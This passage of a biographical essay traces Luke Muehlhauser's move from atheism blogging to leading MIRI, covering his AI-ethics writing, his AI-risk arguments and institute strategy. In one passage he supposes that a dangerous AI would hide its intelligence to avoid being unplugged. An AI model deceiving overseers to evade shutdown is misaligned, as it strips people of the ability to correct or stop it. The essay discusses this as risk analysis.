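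Muehlhauser wrote this after he became executive director, and the only date he gives is "mid 2010, I think," for finding Less Wrong. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists April 2011 as the start of his internship, which was apparently the same position as the visiting fellowship. In the interview MIRI published on September 15, he said the institute had hired him on September 1, after months of volunteer work. He had helped organize and teach a one-week rationality camp for more than 20 people, written dozens of articles, and led the writing of the institute's strategic plan. The institute made him executive director on November 7.

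These sources agree on the order of events, but Muehlhauser may have reacted less suddenly than he remembered. If he read Good's paragraph in mid-2010, he took most of a year to leave his job. He also kept the podcast going, releasing episodes in January and February 2011, and in September he still described himself as a podcast host. Another possibility is that he had been reading Less Wrong for some months before he came across Good.

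He was writing about AI before the Yudkowsky interview came out. The archive of LessWrong (2011) lists six of his posts from January 25 to 29. One collected links on the philosophy of AI, while another, on a Bayesian argument for God, belonged to his old subject. His two posts from January 29 drew 578 comments in total. In the first, he asked what Yudkowsky's theory of ethics was. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had got the ethics right, thought that anyone planning a Friendly AI urgently needed to, and hoped to work on the problem himself.

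The second, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, summarized a 58-page paper in which Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, had restated and defended Good's argument. Chalmers added a reason to expect smarter-than-human AI soon after human-level AI: most methods that could produce human-level AI could be extended to produce smarter AI. He acknowledged that a catastrophe such as a nuclear war could interrupt the process. On February 13, a week after announcing the podcast episode, Muehlhauser posted the first part of a draft book titled "Ethics and Superintelligence."

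### What part the interview played

The only evidence that the interview persuaded Muehlhauser is that he released it in February and was at the institute by April. In his own account, he credits Good's paragraph and the month of reading, and never mentions the interview. He may have recorded the interview before the January posts, but he says he did his reading before he began writing for Less Wrong, so it is unlikely that he went into the interview undecided about whether the subject mattered.

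It is much more likely that the interview recorded an interest he already had. One of his later examples does closely resemble Yudkowsky's podcast example of an AI that cannot get bored. In September he told MIRI that a powerful AI programmed to maximize pleasure might kill everyone and fill the solar system with tiny digital minds, all repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. But Yudkowsky had made the same point in essays two years before the podcast, and Muehlhauser had read nearly all of his work, so he need not have taken the example from their conversation.

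The interview might also have helped Muehlhauser's application to the institute, since it gave him an hour with its co-founder. But Michael Anissimov, who interviewed him for the institute, attributed its interest to how quickly Muehlhauser had gained over 10,000 points of "karma," the score that Less Wrong members earn from readers' votes. Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, had then suggested that he apply. Less Wrong had brought other people to the institute too. Timelines quotes a 2009 statement by the institute that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it through the site.

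Muehlhauser writes in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* that some close readers of Common Sense Atheism followed him to Less Wrong when he started writing about AI risk. They had thought the whole subject "pretty kooky," but they respected his willingness to change his mind, and when he took it seriously they wondered whether they had missed something. He does not mention the podcast there. After he had become the institute's director, Carrier still described him to readers as the "brilliant and balanced" author of Common Sense Atheism.

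Not all of Muehlhauser's readers shared his new interest. *Luke Muehlhauser*, an entry on a wiki hostile to Less Wrong, jokes that his long series of blog posts on reading Yudkowsky "pretty much bored his audience to death." He recommended the podcast episode as an introduction, hoping to bring listeners to Less Wrong. It may well have brought some, but nobody seems to have counted them.

### What he brought from the blog

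Muehlhauser had spent years asking what makes a desire good, and Friendly AI made the question practical. At the institute he worked on what he called "friendliness content," meaning what a good AI should want. Fyfe's desirism, which judges a desire by whether it tends to fulfill other desires, was a poor fit because, as a Less Wrong reader pointed out, a superintelligent AI could change everyone's desires, including its own. Such an AI could satisfy the theory by making everyone want the same easily obtained thing.

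By 2012 he favored a different approach. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) used thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. It recommended "ideal preference" theories, which, like Yudkowsky's proposal, start from what people would want on reflection. As an example, Muehlhauser had told MIRI that he wanted to eat salty food all day but wished he didn't, and that he certainly didn't want an AI to feed it to him.

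He was less convincing when he tried to get around one of the obstacles with neuroscience. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions of fairness. Muehlhauser said that the brain records how strongly a person wants things, not just which they prefer, and that this avoids Arrow's result. But avoiding it also requires a way to compare the strength of desires between people. Suppose brain scans show that Ann wants a park twice as much as a library, and Bob wants the library twice as much as the park. We still wouldn't know whether Ann wants the park more than Bob wants the library.

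Muehlhauser later gave this difficulty more weight. Answering questions on Reddit in August 2012, he said that combining many people's preferences raised "serious difficulties" and that the kind of Friendly AI the institute hoped for might be impossible. He thought nobody would know without trying.

Muehlhauser had taught himself philosophy by summarizing it for other people, and he now did the same with research on AI. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time as director, says he was preparing one survey of recent progress in AI and another of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI.

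He also kept interviewing people who disagreed with him. For a series on AI with general, humanlike abilities, he interviewed Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build such a system and had been the institute's director of research until 2010. Muehlhauser began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by listing what the two of them agreed on. The institute published 75 interviews in 2013 and 2014, according to Timelines, but gave them lower priority in mid-2014 because it was learning less from each one.

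### His case for AI risk

Muehlhauser took most of his argument from Yudkowsky but relied on more familiar evidence. When Anissimov asked why smarter-than-human AI was possible, Muehlhauser gave two reasons. First, the human brain processes information using "meat," which is just the first material evolution happened to produce, and a faster and more durable material should be able to do better. Second, machines had overtaken people at chess, the quiz show Jeopardy and reading road signs, and he saw little reason for this to stop. The second reason is weaker than it sounds because each of those machines could do only one thing, but it was still a fair reason to expect machines to overtake people at more tasks.

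He also relied less than Yudkowsky on one AI getting far ahead of everyone else. Asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI, he said that it would hide how intelligent it was. He added that even if one team did unplug its AI, others would be only months or years behind, and nobody could keep unplugging dangerous AIs forever. This picture of several teams close together is nearer to Hanson's view of how AI would develop. But Muehlhauser's solution was the same as Yudkowsky's, a Friendly AI that could keep the world safe better than people could. He did not explain how the team that built it would stay far enough ahead of its rivals for that to work.

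By January 2012, as executive director, Muehlhauser was making the case more bluntly. In *Luke Muehlhauser*, the interviewer Nikola Danaylov (2012) highlighted Muehlhauser's statement that "Superhuman AI is coming this century" and would "by default" be disastrous for humanity. Muehlhauser then appealed for donations and for researchers who could help with mathematics, decision theory or cognitive science.

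On Reddit that August, he was more cautious about dates. He thought superhuman AI could arrive within a wide range of years, most likely around 2060, if no other catastrophe happened first. He also said that fewer than five people in the world were doing serious technical research on Friendly AI full-time.

### The missing degree and the charge of fanaticism

Some critics held Muehlhauser's lack of a degree against him, and Danaylov asked him about it. Muehlhauser had already told MIRI that he learned "better and faster as an autodidact." This is a reasonable defense for someone hired to summarize research and run a small organization, especially after he had done both as a volunteer. It is weaker for original work in neuroscience or economics, where a self-taught writer can miss an objection that specialists know well, as he did with Arrow's theorem.

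Muehlhauser raised a more personal criticism himself in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He imagined a skeptic saying that he had grown up expecting a powerful being to arrive and end the world, lost that faith, and replaced it with a similar belief about machines. He admitted that parts of this were true and that he was drawn to "epic" things, such as the film *Avatar*. But he didn't remember ever feeling that Christ's return was near or that he was on a cosmic mission to save souls, though his church taught both.

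He also replied that a story about his psychology did not address the evidence for an intelligence explosion. He conceded that it gave readers some reason to discount what he said, and asked them to be very skeptical of it. In his defense, he cited the readers who had followed him and the institute's staff, who had promoted him partly because they saw him admit mistakes and act on arguments. This is some evidence of his character. But the staff already shared his conclusion, and the readers had followed him partly out of trust, so their support is weak evidence that the conclusion was true.

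### Running the institute

Muehlhauser took over an organization from which two former employees had stolen about $119,000 in 2009. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long explanation of why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the organization to donors.

Timelines says people later credited Muehlhauser with turning the institute around, making it more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Under him, the institute handed its rationality training to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, and sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. The institute took its present name in January 2013. That April, Muehlhauser announced it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. By September, it had held four research workshops on logic and probability.

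He and Yudkowsky defended this plan in October 2013 to Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of the meeting. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to one another about the institute's strategy but didn't really know what it was doing or why.

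Yudkowsky answered that civilization wasn't dealing with the problem, so the institute should "just go do it." Muehlhauser had changed his mind about strategy at the beginning of that year, for a wider mix of reasons. He too thought that nobody else would do the technical work, but he also expected it to teach the institute things about the future of AI that it couldn't learn "from a philosopher's chair." Mathematical problems attracted very able people and got more attention from universities, and other groups had taken over the institute's earlier work on community building and strategy.

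The visitors questioned whether an AI's builders had to design it for safety from the start. Muehlhauser said they did. He thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other techniques, but that such a system would be hard to make safe afterward. Steinhardt thought the choice was less stark, and that the more safety research people did, the later in an AI's development they could apply it. Amodei asked whether an AI would be dangerous just because its vision system was a neural network that nobody fully understood.

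Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about the vision system, since it would only identify what was in front of the AI. He worried about learned programs that controlled how an AI acted, and above all how it rewrote itself, because one mistake there could permanently change its goals. He also doubted that tests could show that an AI was safe. It might pass 10,000 simulated trials and still fail in the real world, where it would face conditions the trials had not covered.

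Muehlhauser's guess about the fastest route has held up well. Companies, including Amodei's, built their most capable systems with machine learning and then had to look for ways to make them safe. The institute had wanted to avoid this situation, and its plan to design a safe AI from scratch was of little use to the people facing it.

Muehlhauser left in 2015, and Nate Soares succeeded him. Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky helped to lead, which is now called Coefficient Giving. He started as a research analyst and worked on subjects including animal consciousness and forecasting. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he is now a managing director and leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy.
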